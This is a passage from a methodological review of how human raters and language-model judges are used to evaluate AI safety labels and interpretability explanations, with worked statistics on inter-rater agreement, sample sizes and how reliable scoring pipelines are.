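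With more disputes, the effect is large, as in the example from section 2. Take the mixture from section 1 again: 400 clear responses, with 95% of people on one side, and 100 contested ones, with 60%. Two raters label everything. They can be expected to agree on

400 × (0.95² + 0.05²) + 100 × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 362 + 52 = 414

of the 500 responses. Now suppose that the judge always gives the label most people would give.

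| | Human agreement | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all 500, first rater's labels as the reference | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| all 500, a third rater settles disputes | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| only the 414 undisputed responses | 100% | 95.9% |

The judge is the same in every row, but removing the disputed items raises its measured accuracy by 8 points over scoring against a single rater's labels and by 3.5 points over scoring against settled labels. Human agreement rises to 100% because the team deleted every item the raters disagreed on. A new pair of raters would agree on only about 86% of the 414 remaining responses, since these include 52 contested responses on which the original raters happened to agree.

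The accuracy figure then overstates how accurate the judge will be when it scores a benchmark. Nobody removes the contested responses there, so they make up 20% of the total instead of the 13% left in the cleaned set. Models that often give borderline answers will have more contested responses, so the error can also distort comparisons between models.

A team that removes disputed items can still report how many there were and the judge's accuracy with and without them. It can also publish the disputed items with each rater's label, which for *LPS-BENCH* would have meant publishing six more items.

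## Human ratings and descriptions of what is inside a model

Nobody can look up what a feature inside a model represents, so interpretability researchers depend on people to interpret features. In the best-known early studies, each feature was interpreted only once.

### What raters see and what they decide

Raters usually work from a dashboard, a page of evidence about one feature. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) used dashboards with the 20 passages where a feature was most active, a random selection of passages where it was less active, and the words it made the model more likely to produce next. For image models, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed people nine images that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps of where it is active in each image, and a computer-generated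 image designed to activate it as much as possible.

In some studies, raters say only whether a feature is interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". In others, they describe in their own words what the feature represents, or judge whether an existing description fits.

Researchers can measure exactly when a feature is active on any text, but this doesn't tell them which concept it stands for. If the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly all mention wolves, foxes or dogs, then "plural nouns", "animals" and "the dog family" all fit. Passages with weaker activity may rule out one or two of these, but several descriptions can still fit all the passages shown.

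An older test uses a question with a checkable answer instead of descriptions. People see images that activate a feature strongly and images that barely activate it, then pick which of two new images activates it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Colin and colleagues repeated the test on two image models, but replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones that carry almost no information. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because they could work out what the feature was *not* about. In the original study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 seem more interpretable. Subtracting the new baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, by about 26 points to 23.

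In their own study, Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Software calculates where it is active, so nobody has to judge the clicks. But a person can click in the right place without being able to say what is there, so this test can't replace descriptions.

### The studies behind early claims about sparse autoencoders

In 2024, several teams proposed new kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) that rebuilt a model's activity from its features more accurately. To show that the new features were still interpretable, they asked a few people to rate some of them.

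Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gated SAEs with standard ones. For the language model Pythia-2.8B, five raters each rated one feature from each of 30 SAEs, 150 features in total. For Gemma-7B, six raters each rated one feature from each of 24 SAEs and a seventh rated two from each, 192 in total. Raters did not know which kind of SAE a feature came from.

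*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) used nearly the same design for JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature counts as active only above a learned threshold. Five raters each looked at one feature from each of 81 SAEs, 27 of each of three kinds, and judged whether it was "mostly monosemantic", meaning that it responds to one concept rather than several unrelated ones.

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Two of the authors "collectively inspected" 30 features from each of 14 SAEs.

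| Features from | N | K | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated and standard SAEs, Pythia-2.8B | 150 | 1 | 5 |
| Gated and standard SAEs, Gemma-7B | 192 | 1 | 7 |
| JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs | 405 | 1 | 5 |
| attention-output SAEs | 420 | 1 joint verdict | 2 |

None of these features has two independent ratings, so nobody can calculate how well the raters agreed. If one rater said "yes" to 80% of features and another to 50%, the second may have been stricter or may have been given harder features.

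The JumpReLU study could have measured agreement between its five raters by giving up a little coverage. If each rater had spent 20 of their 81 ratings on the same 20 features, the study would have covered 325 features instead of 405 and produced 200 pairs of ratings to compare.

### Does "similarly interpretable" follow?

*Jumping Ahead* reports that people rated features from all three kinds of SAE as similarly interpretable. Each kind had 135 rated features. If raters say "yes" to about 60% of features, the difference between two kinds has a standard error of

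√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 135) = 0.060

or 6 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore extends about 12 points either way. Even if two kinds had received identical ratings, one could still be 10 points better than the other. A study of this size would detect a true 10-point difference only about four times in ten. (Each rater saw all the SAEs, so an analysis that compared ratings within each rater could do slightly better.)

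Unreliable ratings make a real difference harder to see. Suppose each rater gives the verdict a large panel would give on 80% of features, whether that verdict is "yes" or "no". A true difference of 10 points then shrinks to

10 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 6 points

and the study would detect it only about one time in six. Careless raters would make almost any two SAEs look similarly interpretable. Agreement between raters would have shown how serious this problem was, but with one rating per feature it's unknown.

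The ratings rule out a very large loss of interpretability. To claim more, a team would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval falls within that margin.

The claim about Gated SAEs has better support. The team paired each Gated feature with a standard one from the same part of the same model, rated by the same person. This cancels most differences in strictness between raters. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded that Gated features are "at least comparable", which fits an interval that starts at 0. But the team calculated the interval as if the 171 pairs were independent, although one person rated a quarter of the Gemma features.

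For the attention-output SAEs, the share of interpretable features ranged from 60% to 97%. Kissane and colleagues say that most features were interpretable in every SAE, but for three of the 14 the 95% interval includes 50%. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, two people judged an average of 80% of 360 features interpretable. The choice of features makes that figure uncertain by about 4 points, but it also depends on how strict the two raters were. They were strict, expecting for instance a clear pattern in all 20 top passages, and they acknowledge that their judgment was subjective. More lenient raters would have raised the figure for every layer.

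Large differences can be informative even when the evidence is this thin. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had people rate interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen SAE features averaged 52.8, and randomly chosen neurons, the model's original units, averaged 32.6. A few raters' habits are much less likely to explain a gap of 20 points than a gap of 3. The researchers call the raters "crowdworkers" but recruited them from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. The paper doesn't report how many took part, and Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have varied more.

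### When several people rate the same feature

In a few recent studies, more than one person rated the same items. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated the same 40 features. Their agreement on whether an explanation was plausible was high (kappa = 0.83), but both already worked in interpretability.

For *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people scored the same explanations of a generative network on seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.02 and an ICC for a single rater averaging 0.07. The paper attributes the low figures to raters with different expertise using the scale differently, and notes that 78% of pairs of scores were within one point of each other.

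The 78% is weak evidence of agreement. If raters scored at random, giving 30% threes, 40% fours and 30% fives, 82% of pairs would be within one point and 34% would match exactly. The actual share of exact matches was 32%. If the raters differed only in strictness, they would still rank the explanations the same way, and the "consistency" version of the ICC from section 3 would be high, but the reliability table gives only the version that counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Alpha and the ICC would also be pushed towards zero if all the explanations were about equally good. Whether the raters ranked the explanations differently or the explanations were about equally good, one person's score is almost no help in telling which explanation is better.

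Free descriptions are harder to compare than scores. Colin and colleagues collected about three descriptions per feature, used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, and measured how similar the lists were. Average similarity ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across six image models. The models can be ranked by these figures, but the figures aren't corrected for chance as kappa is, and even descriptions of unrelated features may be somewhat similar. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures how closely descriptions agree. It reports six raters, but two are AI models, so R is 4.

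Colin and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their descriptions. People were most confident on average about features from one model, DINOv2 (3.68 out of 5), but agreed with each other least about them. A team with one rater per feature can't use that rater's confidence in place of a second rater.

### Written descriptions as the answer key

Once people have described a set of features, other researchers can use the descriptions as reference answers. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 descriptions released with *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Only 235 of them are distinct, and 593 features (82%) share their description with at least one other. The most common, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features in two language models. (The two models' counts add up to 747, and the one duplicate that McCann mentions doesn't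 explain the drop to 722.)

A description in this set narrows the possibilities from 722 features to about seven on average. Notes on individual features show that a shared description often hides differences. Some of the "plural nouns" features are active mainly in scientific text, and one note reads "not sure if spurious". Some sharing is harmless, since a model may represent plural nouns in several layers and the same description would be accurate for all of them. Marks and colleagues were also studying how models match verbs to subjects, so many of their features should concern singular and plural.

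A benchmark that used the 722 descriptions as its answer key and counted exact matches would give a score of 14% to a method that answered "plural nouns" every time. It would mark "plural nouns in scientific text" wrong on a feature labeled "plural nouns", even if the longer description was more accurate. It would also treat descriptions that mean the same thing as different answers. The set contains "promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9), so it probably has fewer than 235 distinct meanings.

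A more useful test is whether a description distinguishes a feature from its closest neighbours. McCann proposes choosing pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and asking a judge which text fits the description better. If both features are active on plural nouns, the description "plural nouns" would score about 50%, the same as guessing. McCann designed this test for a model judge, but people could do it too.

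Even a distinctive description may reflect who wrote it. McCann attributes each description to an expert author but does not say how many experts there were. Marks and colleagues noticed that their recruited raters often described features by topic, such as "text about politics", and missed grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. They treat this as an error and have some evidence, since they had selected many of the features for their effect on the model's choice of verb form. But people who study grammar may also see it too readily. Having a few linguists and a few non-linguists describe the same 50 features would show how much the descriptions depend on the writer's background.

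### Labelling the concept instead of judging the explanation

In most human tests of a neuron's description, people look at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and say whether the description fits. This can't show whether the description is too broad. For example, if a neuron's top images all show lizards, "animals" fits them even if the neuron ignores every other animal.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave crowdworkers a simpler task. Workers saw 15 images and a concept, such as "lizard", and ticked the images that contained it. They didn't judge the neuron itself, so they needed no knowledge of interpretability. The explanation's score is the correlation, over the whole dataset, between how active the neuron is and whether the concept is present.

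Labelling every image three times would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. A small random sample would be cheaper but wouldn't work for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none. The team's procedure deals with this as follows:

1. Let SigLIP, an AI model that scores how well an image matches a text, estimate where the concept appears.
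2. Choose images at random, but give a higher chance to those where the neuron's activity and SigLIP's estimate suggest that the image matters most for the correlation.
3. Have two workers label each of 90 chosen images.
4. Combine the two answers into a probability that the concept is present.
5. Calculate the correlation, counting each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. An image that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much.

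Steps 2 and 5 together are called importance sampling. On average it gives the same correlation as labelling everything, and it needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

To estimate the error rate that step 4 requires, nine workers labelled each of 300 images for five neurons with clear concepts. Their answers differed from the labels in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, 13% of the time. ImageNet's labels also come from people, and each image has only one label, so a worker who correctly spots a lizard in a picture labelled as something else may count as wrong. The error rate is probably higher for vaguer concepts.

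With a 13% error rate, a single "yes" is poor evidence for a rare concept, just as a single "unsafe" label is for a rare harm (section 3). Suppose the concept appears in 1% of images. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is present after one "yes" is

0.87 × 0.01 / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.99) = 0.063

There are so many images without the concept that mistaken ticks far outnumber correct ones.

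| Workers' answers | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|
| one "yes" | 6% |
| two "yes" | 31% |
| two "yes", one "no" | 6% |
| three "yes" | 75% |

A majority vote would label the third row "present", although one "yes" cancels out the "no" and leaves the same evidence as a single "yes".

The 75% figure holds only if workers make mistakes independently. It is too high if they tend to mistake the same salamander for a lizard. The formula also assumes that workers miss a concept as often as they tick one that isn't there, but people who tick boxes quickly probably miss concepts more often. If they missed 25% of lizards but wrongly ticked only 3% of other images, a single "yes" would mean a 20% chance that the image shows a lizard, instead of 6%. A team should therefore measure the two error rates separately.

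### How much of the saving comes from people

Oikarinen and colleagues scored five explanation methods on 100 neurons in each of two image models. The study cost $720, or $0.72 for each of 1,000 explanations. They estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000, 150 times as much, without their cost-saving methods.

Choosing the images well accounts for a factor of 30, and using SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of the flat 1% in Bayes' rule accounts for the remaining factor of 5. With the flat 1%, the Bayesian method did about as well as a majority vote. Based on these factors, a study that used SigLIP only to choose images would cost about $3,600 to reach the same accuracy.

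SigLIP's estimate, which the team limits to between 0.1% and 99.9%, can also outweigh the workers' answers. If the estimate is at the upper limit and both workers say the concept is absent, the combined probability that it is present is still 96%.

This affects the comparison between methods. The winner, Linear Explanations, used SigLIP to produce its explanations. With SigLIP's estimates in the labels, it beat the runner-up by 0.029 on one model and 0.052 on the other. With the flat 1% instead, its leads were 0.021 and 0.028, each about 1.2 standard errors if the methods' errors are independent. Linear Explanations may well be the best of the five methods, but the workers' labels alone are only weak evidence of that. The team published both sets of results.

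### Concept annotations and hand-made circuits

Researchers can also compare features with existing image labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used datasets in which people had marked attributes of each picture, such as whether a bird has a striped belly. They looked for SAE features, or small groups of features, that are active on the pictures with a given attribute. This method needs no new raters, but its results depend on the choices of the people who listed the attributes and labelled the pictures, so a feature for wet feathers gets no credit if that attribute wasn't listed.

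A feature can also match a label by accident, for example if it responds to branches and striped birds usually sit on branches. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute and checked whether the matched features changed in the right direction. Larger SAEs matched the human labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes, so a benchmark with only the human labels would have favoured SAEs that are too large.

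For language models, the reference is often a circuit, a set of model parts that researchers believe carries out a task together. A well-known example explains how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Five researchers worked it out by hand, and later researchers have tested automatic methods against such circuits. If a method finds a part that isn't in the reference, the benchmark counts it as a mistake, even when the people who identified the circuit had missed that part.

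Later work revises these references. Kissane and colleagues used SAEs to re-examine this circuit and found the earlier understanding incomplete. They also estimate that at least 90% of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, the units from which researchers often build circuits, have several unrelated roles. A head's label from one task may therefore be correct and still leave out most of what the head does. In another case, heads that had seemed redundant turned out to differ in when they continue a repeated passage. Some mainly do so after a long match with earlier text, and others after a short one.

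### Models with a known mechanism

Researchers can avoid guessing a model's mechanism by building it in. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The program specifies what each part of the transformer does, so researchers don't need raters to label the parts.

However, compiled models look unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they don't pack several features into the same units, which trained models are thought to do. *InterpBench* (2024) warns that a method tuned on compiled models may not suit real ones. It instead trains a network with more natural weights to follow the compiled circuit, while penalising any influence from parts outside it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses these networks to test AI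 agents, tracing each part back to the program variable it implements.

This settles who decides what a part does, but raters or a validated model judge must still decide whether a written explanation means the same as the variable in the program. The programs also cover small, well-defined tasks that a few people chose. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cautions that findings on synthetic models may not carry over to naturally trained ones. Success on known mechanisms is therefore good evidence that a method can find a circuit of that kind, but weaker evidence that it can find a feature for sarcasm in a commercial chatbot.

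In a naturally trained model, researchers can sometimes test human judgments by acting on them. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They inspected the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. This showed that the judgments were useful without needing a second rater, but it tested the 55 features as a group, so several of the individual judgments could still be wrong.

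## Automated interpretability scores and the people they were checked against

A sparse autoencoder can have from 16,000 to 262,000 features, while the human studies in the last section covered at most a few hundred each. Researchers therefore leave most of the describing and judging to language models, and support this practice with small checks against people.

### The pipeline and its four scores

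1. Run the model under study over a large body of text (the corpus) and record where a feature is active.
2. Show some of the most active passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description.
3. Give the description and other passages to a second model, the scorer, which predicts where the feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activity. How well they match is the feature's explanation score.

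*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature with the description "words describing round or circular shapes". The scorer had to decide whether the feature would be active on each of 15 short texts, including one about a watch with a circular bezel and one about the eleventh round of a sports season.

| Score | What the scorer does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
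| simulation | predicts how active the feature is on each token (a word or part of a word) | correlation between predicted and actual activity |
| detection | sorts whole passages into active and inactive | how well the sorting separates the two (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
| fuzzing | judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | how well it tells correct marks from incorrect ones |
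| purity | rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept | whether the feature is most active on the passages that express it |

A description that identifies the right topic but the wrong words can score well on detection and badly on fuzzing. Purity is low when a feature also responds strongly to something the description leaves out.

None of the four scores requires human labels, because the scorer's answers are compared with the recorded activity. People are needed only to check whether the scorer behaves as a person would.

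### 97.3% matching predictions and a correlation of 0.74

Jin and colleagues propose C2R, a change to how SAEs are trained, and use GPT-5-mini's scores to show that C2R leaves features about as interpretable as before. To check the scorer, they had three people from their university do the work of both the describing model and the scoring model on 30 features. For each feature, each person studied the passages where it was active, wrote a description, and then predicted whether it would be active on 15 new texts, for a total of 450 predictions per person.

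The three people's predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between human and model scores averaged only 0.74 (0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 for each person).

Both figures can be right, because the match rate counts single predictions while the correlation compares whole features. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 mismatches in 450 predictions. Suppose they fall on 12 different features. The human and model scores then differ by one prediction out of 15 on those 12 features and are identical on the other 18. If human and model scores are equally spread out,

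r = 1 − V(differences) / (2 × V(scores))

where V is the variance, and V(differences) is 12/30 = 0.4. If the features' scores have a standard deviation of 3 correct predictions out of 15, r is 0.98. If the standard deviation is only 0.9, r falls to 0.75. The five kinds of SAE in the study averaged 88% to 92%, so most features were probably close together near the top, where one prediction more or less can change a feature's rank.

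The match rate is well above chance. Six of the 15 texts in the printed example, or 40%, contain a word such as "round" or "circular". If the same share of all texts were active, people and model would match on 52% by chance, and a 97.3% match rate would mean a kappa of about 0.94. The scorer can clearly stand in for these three people on single predictions. The correlation is a better guide to whether it can rank features, and with 30 features its 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

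Jin and colleagues compare each person with the model but not with the other people. The first two people matched the model on 97.8% and 96.7% of texts. They could differ from each other only on texts where at least one of them differed from the model, so they must have matched each other on at least 94.5%.

The check is too small to show whether the scorer favours one kind of SAE. SAEs trained with and without C2R differ by 0.3 points on the automated score. If about half of the 30 features came from each kind and scores have a standard deviation of 6 points (0.9 predictions out of 15), a human comparison of the two kinds would have a standard error of about 2 points.

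### High agreement on one question, lower on another

*From Input to Output* uses a model judge for a harder question, whether a description correctly links what activates a feature to what the feature makes the model write. For example, a feature active on words for cats might make words like "cute" more likely. The two researchers who rated 40 features for the paper (section 6) were both among its authors. They agreed on pass or fail for 37 features, which gives a kappa of 0.83, with an interval from about 0.64 to 1 by the quick formula in section 3. The judge agreed with one rater on 38 features and with the other on 37.

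The same two people also labelled each link as "equivalent" (the same concept at both ends), "shift" (different but related concepts) or "break" (no clear connection). They agreed on only 28 of 40 links, a kappa of 0.58 with an interval from about 0.38 to 0.78. A model assigned the labels behind the paper's finding that 70.7% of well-described features have different meanings at the two ends. The human validation compares the model with people on pass or fail but not on these three labels, so the high kappa on pass or fail does not directly support that finding.

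The 40 features also included low, middle and high scores by design, which makes agreement easier than in a set where most features score alike. A second model judge rescored descriptions from all 250 features by the same rules and agreed with the first judge on only 80.4% of pass decisions, less often than people did. The mix of features may explain this difference, or the authors may have applied "pass" the same way as the judge they had set up.

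### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a language model's experts, which are small networks that each process some of the tokens. A router chooses the experts for each token. The scorer uses a description of an expert to predict whether a passage contains tokens sent to that expert. A small human evaluation supports the scorer, and the paper calls the scorer's agreement with people comparable to people's agreement with each other.

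As with the SAE ratings in section 6, finding no difference in a small sample doesn't show that there is none. Suppose two people agree on 80 of 100 items, and a person and a model agree on 75 of another 100. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to 17 points, so the difference isn't significant, yet the model could agree with people 17 points less often than people agree with each other. To show that the two rates are within 5 points, a team would need about 500 items for each pair, even if both rates came out at exactly 80%. The number of people matters too, since three raters give only three human pairs to compare.

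Even with equal agreement overall, the scorer could still be biased toward one method. RouterInterp's descriptions combine up to 45 features and grow longer with each one. If the scorer rates long descriptions higher than people do, RouterInterp gains an unfair advantage. Reporting human–model agreement separately for each method would reveal this advantage, which the overall rate doesn't show.

### How much the score depends on the pipeline

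These human checks compare people with a model on one set of passages, but the choice of passages can change the score too. To measure such effects, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time:

- the corpus: the Pile (a mixed collection that includes web text), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code
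- the draw: five random selections of 10 passages from the 100 on which the feature was most active
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original description and three paraphrases

They aimed for about 250 active features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for Pythia, then Apertus. An ICC near 1 means features keep their scores when that part of the pipeline changes.

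| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description has little effect on scores, except for fuzzing. Changing the corpus has a large effect, some of which is legitimate, since a feature for Python code should score differently on Wikipedia. That reasoning doesn't justify the variation between draws. A feature's simulation or purity score on one draw barely predicts its score on the next, and the ten best features on two draws overlap about as much as two random picks. Similar descriptions don't show that the scores are stable, since one feature got nearly the same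 description in all five draws while its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE architectures and found that the four pipeline choices together account for more variance than architecture does, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, they attribute 59% of the variance to the draw and less than 7% to architecture in the text, but their detailed table lists 50% and 2%. Architecture's largest share in that table is 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B.

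These percentages may be unreliable. The shares in the table add up to about 100% without the differences between features, which the paper's formula for total variance includes. The effect of the draw is also suspiciously large. The simulation score averaged over all Pythia features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. If each feature's passages had been drawn independently, chance differences would mostly cancel out over some 240 features, and the averages would typically vary by only about 0.02. Something seems to have raised or lowered the scores of many features together, perhaps evaluation passages they shared or a fault in some of the runs.

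Removing these shifts raises the ICC for simulation from −0.02 to only about 0.12, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Scores for single features are therefore still unreliable, but the figures of 59% and 7% may overstate how much the draw outweighs architecture in a pipeline without such shifts.

Comparing scores within one paper is safer than comparing them across papers, because every SAE can get the same corpus, explainer and passages. Lasy and colleagues tested an earlier method that had reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.8 for most experts in its own paper. In their test it averaged 0.38 on one model and 0.31 on the other. The earlier test used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so answering "active" every time would score 0.67. In the newer test, where 15% of passages were active, the same strategy would score 0.26.

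### What more human labels could fix

More human labels would help most with errors by the scorer. Van der Ben and colleagues used only one scorer, so their figures don't show how much the results would change with a different one. If people judged the same passages using the same descriptions, a team could estimate how often the scorer misapplies a description. If people also judged the paraphrases, and their fuzzing verdicts stayed the same when the wording changed, the low ICC for wording would come from the scorer rather than the test. People could also write the descriptions instead of the explainer, but two people often describe a feature differently, so some of this variation would remain.

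Human labels can't remove the variation in scores that comes from the choice of corpus or the passages drawn from it. A person who predicts activity on 20 passages sees the same 20 as the scorer, and another draw would give both of them different ones. The 97.3% match in Jin and colleagues' study could therefore stay the same even if new passages changed every feature's score.

Averaging over more draws reduces the effect of an unlucky one and needs no people. Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.18 for a single draw. The formula for averaged ratings from section 2 gives a reliability of 0.52 for the average of 5 draws and about 0.75 for the average of 14. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw before interpreting any score, and treating results with an ICC below 0.5 with caution. For simulation, it would make sense to find out what shifted the averages before running more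 draws.

### High scores without reading the description

As in the image test in section 6, it is possible to do well in automated scoring with almost none of the intended information. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The site's software cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so the peak is on the ninth token 91% of the time. The marks on these passages nearly always include the ninth token, while the marks on inactive passages rarely do.

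Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked and ignores the description and the text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and on inactive passages, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

The 0.979 score is uncertain because the website doesn't store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. When Chen instead assumed random mark positions on the inactive passages, the rule scored 0.880 and was no longer clearly better than the models (p = 0.16). A rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, which is stronger evidence because the number of marks doesn't depend on the inferred positions.

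A shortcut in the test doesn't mean that scorers used it. The ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 items for each of the two main scorers, and the scorers rarely made the same mistake. For another scorer, 44 of 49 features scored higher on the website's passages than on ordinary text, but a preregistered test did not show that the shortcut had changed the features' order. The risk is greater for scorers trained on such data. A small scorer trained on the website's passages lost 63% of its score on ordinary text, and a copy trained without any descriptions reached 83% of the original's score on new items of the same kind.

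Comparing a scorer's answers with people's wouldn't expose the shortcut, because both can be correct whether or not the description helped. A better control is to give the scorer another feature's description. On ordinary text cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions. Human checks could include shuffled descriptions too. A team can also remove some cues when it builds the test, as Lasy and colleagues did by giving active and inactive passages similar numbers of highlighted tokens.

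### Failures that involve more than one feature

All four scores examine one feature at a time, so they can miss faults in how features divide up a concept. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead, a fault called absorption. Over five training runs, Jin and colleagues' method cut the measured rate of absorption from 0.19 to 0.07, while the average explanation score stayed at 0.931.

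*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault, "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide a concept at an arbitrary boundary. For example, if each feature responds to a random half of mathematical vocabulary, the description "mathematical terms" fits both. Both can score well on detection, because the inactive passages are usually random text with little mathematics. McCann's test from section 6, which uses texts that activate one feature but not its neighbour, would be much more likely to catch this.

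DECODE is an interactive tool for finding such faults. Users first compare pairs of similar features, then check whether descriptions from three explainers fit, and decide whether the SAE or the explainer caused each failure. Each feature ends up in one of five categories: incoherent splitting, well explained, missed syntax, missed context or noisy activation. Kim and colleagues tried it with three domain experts on an SAE with 16,384 features and concluded that it finds and attributes failures efficiently.

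Here R is 3, and N is the small number of features that users label by hand, not 16,384. A classifier trained on those labels sorts the rest. The hand-labelled features aren't a random sample, because the tool recommends typical features first, then borderline ones, then those on which several classifiers disagree. An error rate measured on them would not apply to the other features.

The experts' judgments are also not fully independent of the models. The tool sensibly asks users to find a feature's pattern themselves before judging the descriptions, but it also shows them the models' scores. Kim and colleagues treat agreement between explainers as a sign of reliability, but acknowledge that explainers may share biases. Whether two features have a "clear conceptual boundary" is a matter of judgment, much like the three-way labels in *From Input to Output*, on which two authors reached a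 kappa of only 0.58.

Two outside experts could test the result by independently labelling 100 randomly chosen features, together with their nearest neighbours, without seeing the classifier's labels. How often they agreed would show whether the categories are clear enough to use. If they agreed that 5 of the 100 automatic labels were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 2% to 11%, or roughly 350 to 1,800 of the 16,384 features.

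## Deciding whether disagreement is error or a real difference of view

When two of three raters call a response safe and the third calls it unsafe, the third may have clicked the wrong button, read the guideline differently or spotted a danger that the others missed. Or all three may have understood the response and the guideline but differ about what is harmful. The vote is 2–1 in every case, so a team can't tell from the labels alone how to handle the disagreement.

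### Causes of disagreement and how to test for them

Harvey and colleagues trace labelling problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility (the rater lacks information needed to answer), subjectivity and the rater's identity. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses three broader groups, each with its own remedy: training and quality control for mistakes, better wording for unclear rules, and a discussion of whose views should count when values differ. The table adds a test for each cause.

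| Cause | Test | Result that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| slip | show the same rater the item again later | the rater changes the label | more ratings, attention checks |
| unclear guideline | give new raters the old or the rewritten rule | agreement is higher with the new rule | adopt the new rule and relabel |
| ambiguous item or missing information | ask raters how they understood the item | they describe different situations | add context or allow "can't tell" |
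| differing values | ask for reasons, compare groups | raters agree on the facts and the rule but not on the harm | choose whose judgment to apply, and say so |

The repeat test in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* showed that raters were consistent with themselves, but they agreed poorly with each other on similarity of meaning (0.33) and much better on similarity of form (0.61). Carelessness would have lowered both scores, so the raters probably differed over what "similar meaning" covers. But repeat tests make the job longer, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* warns that tired raters become careless, so a long test can cause some of the errors it counts.

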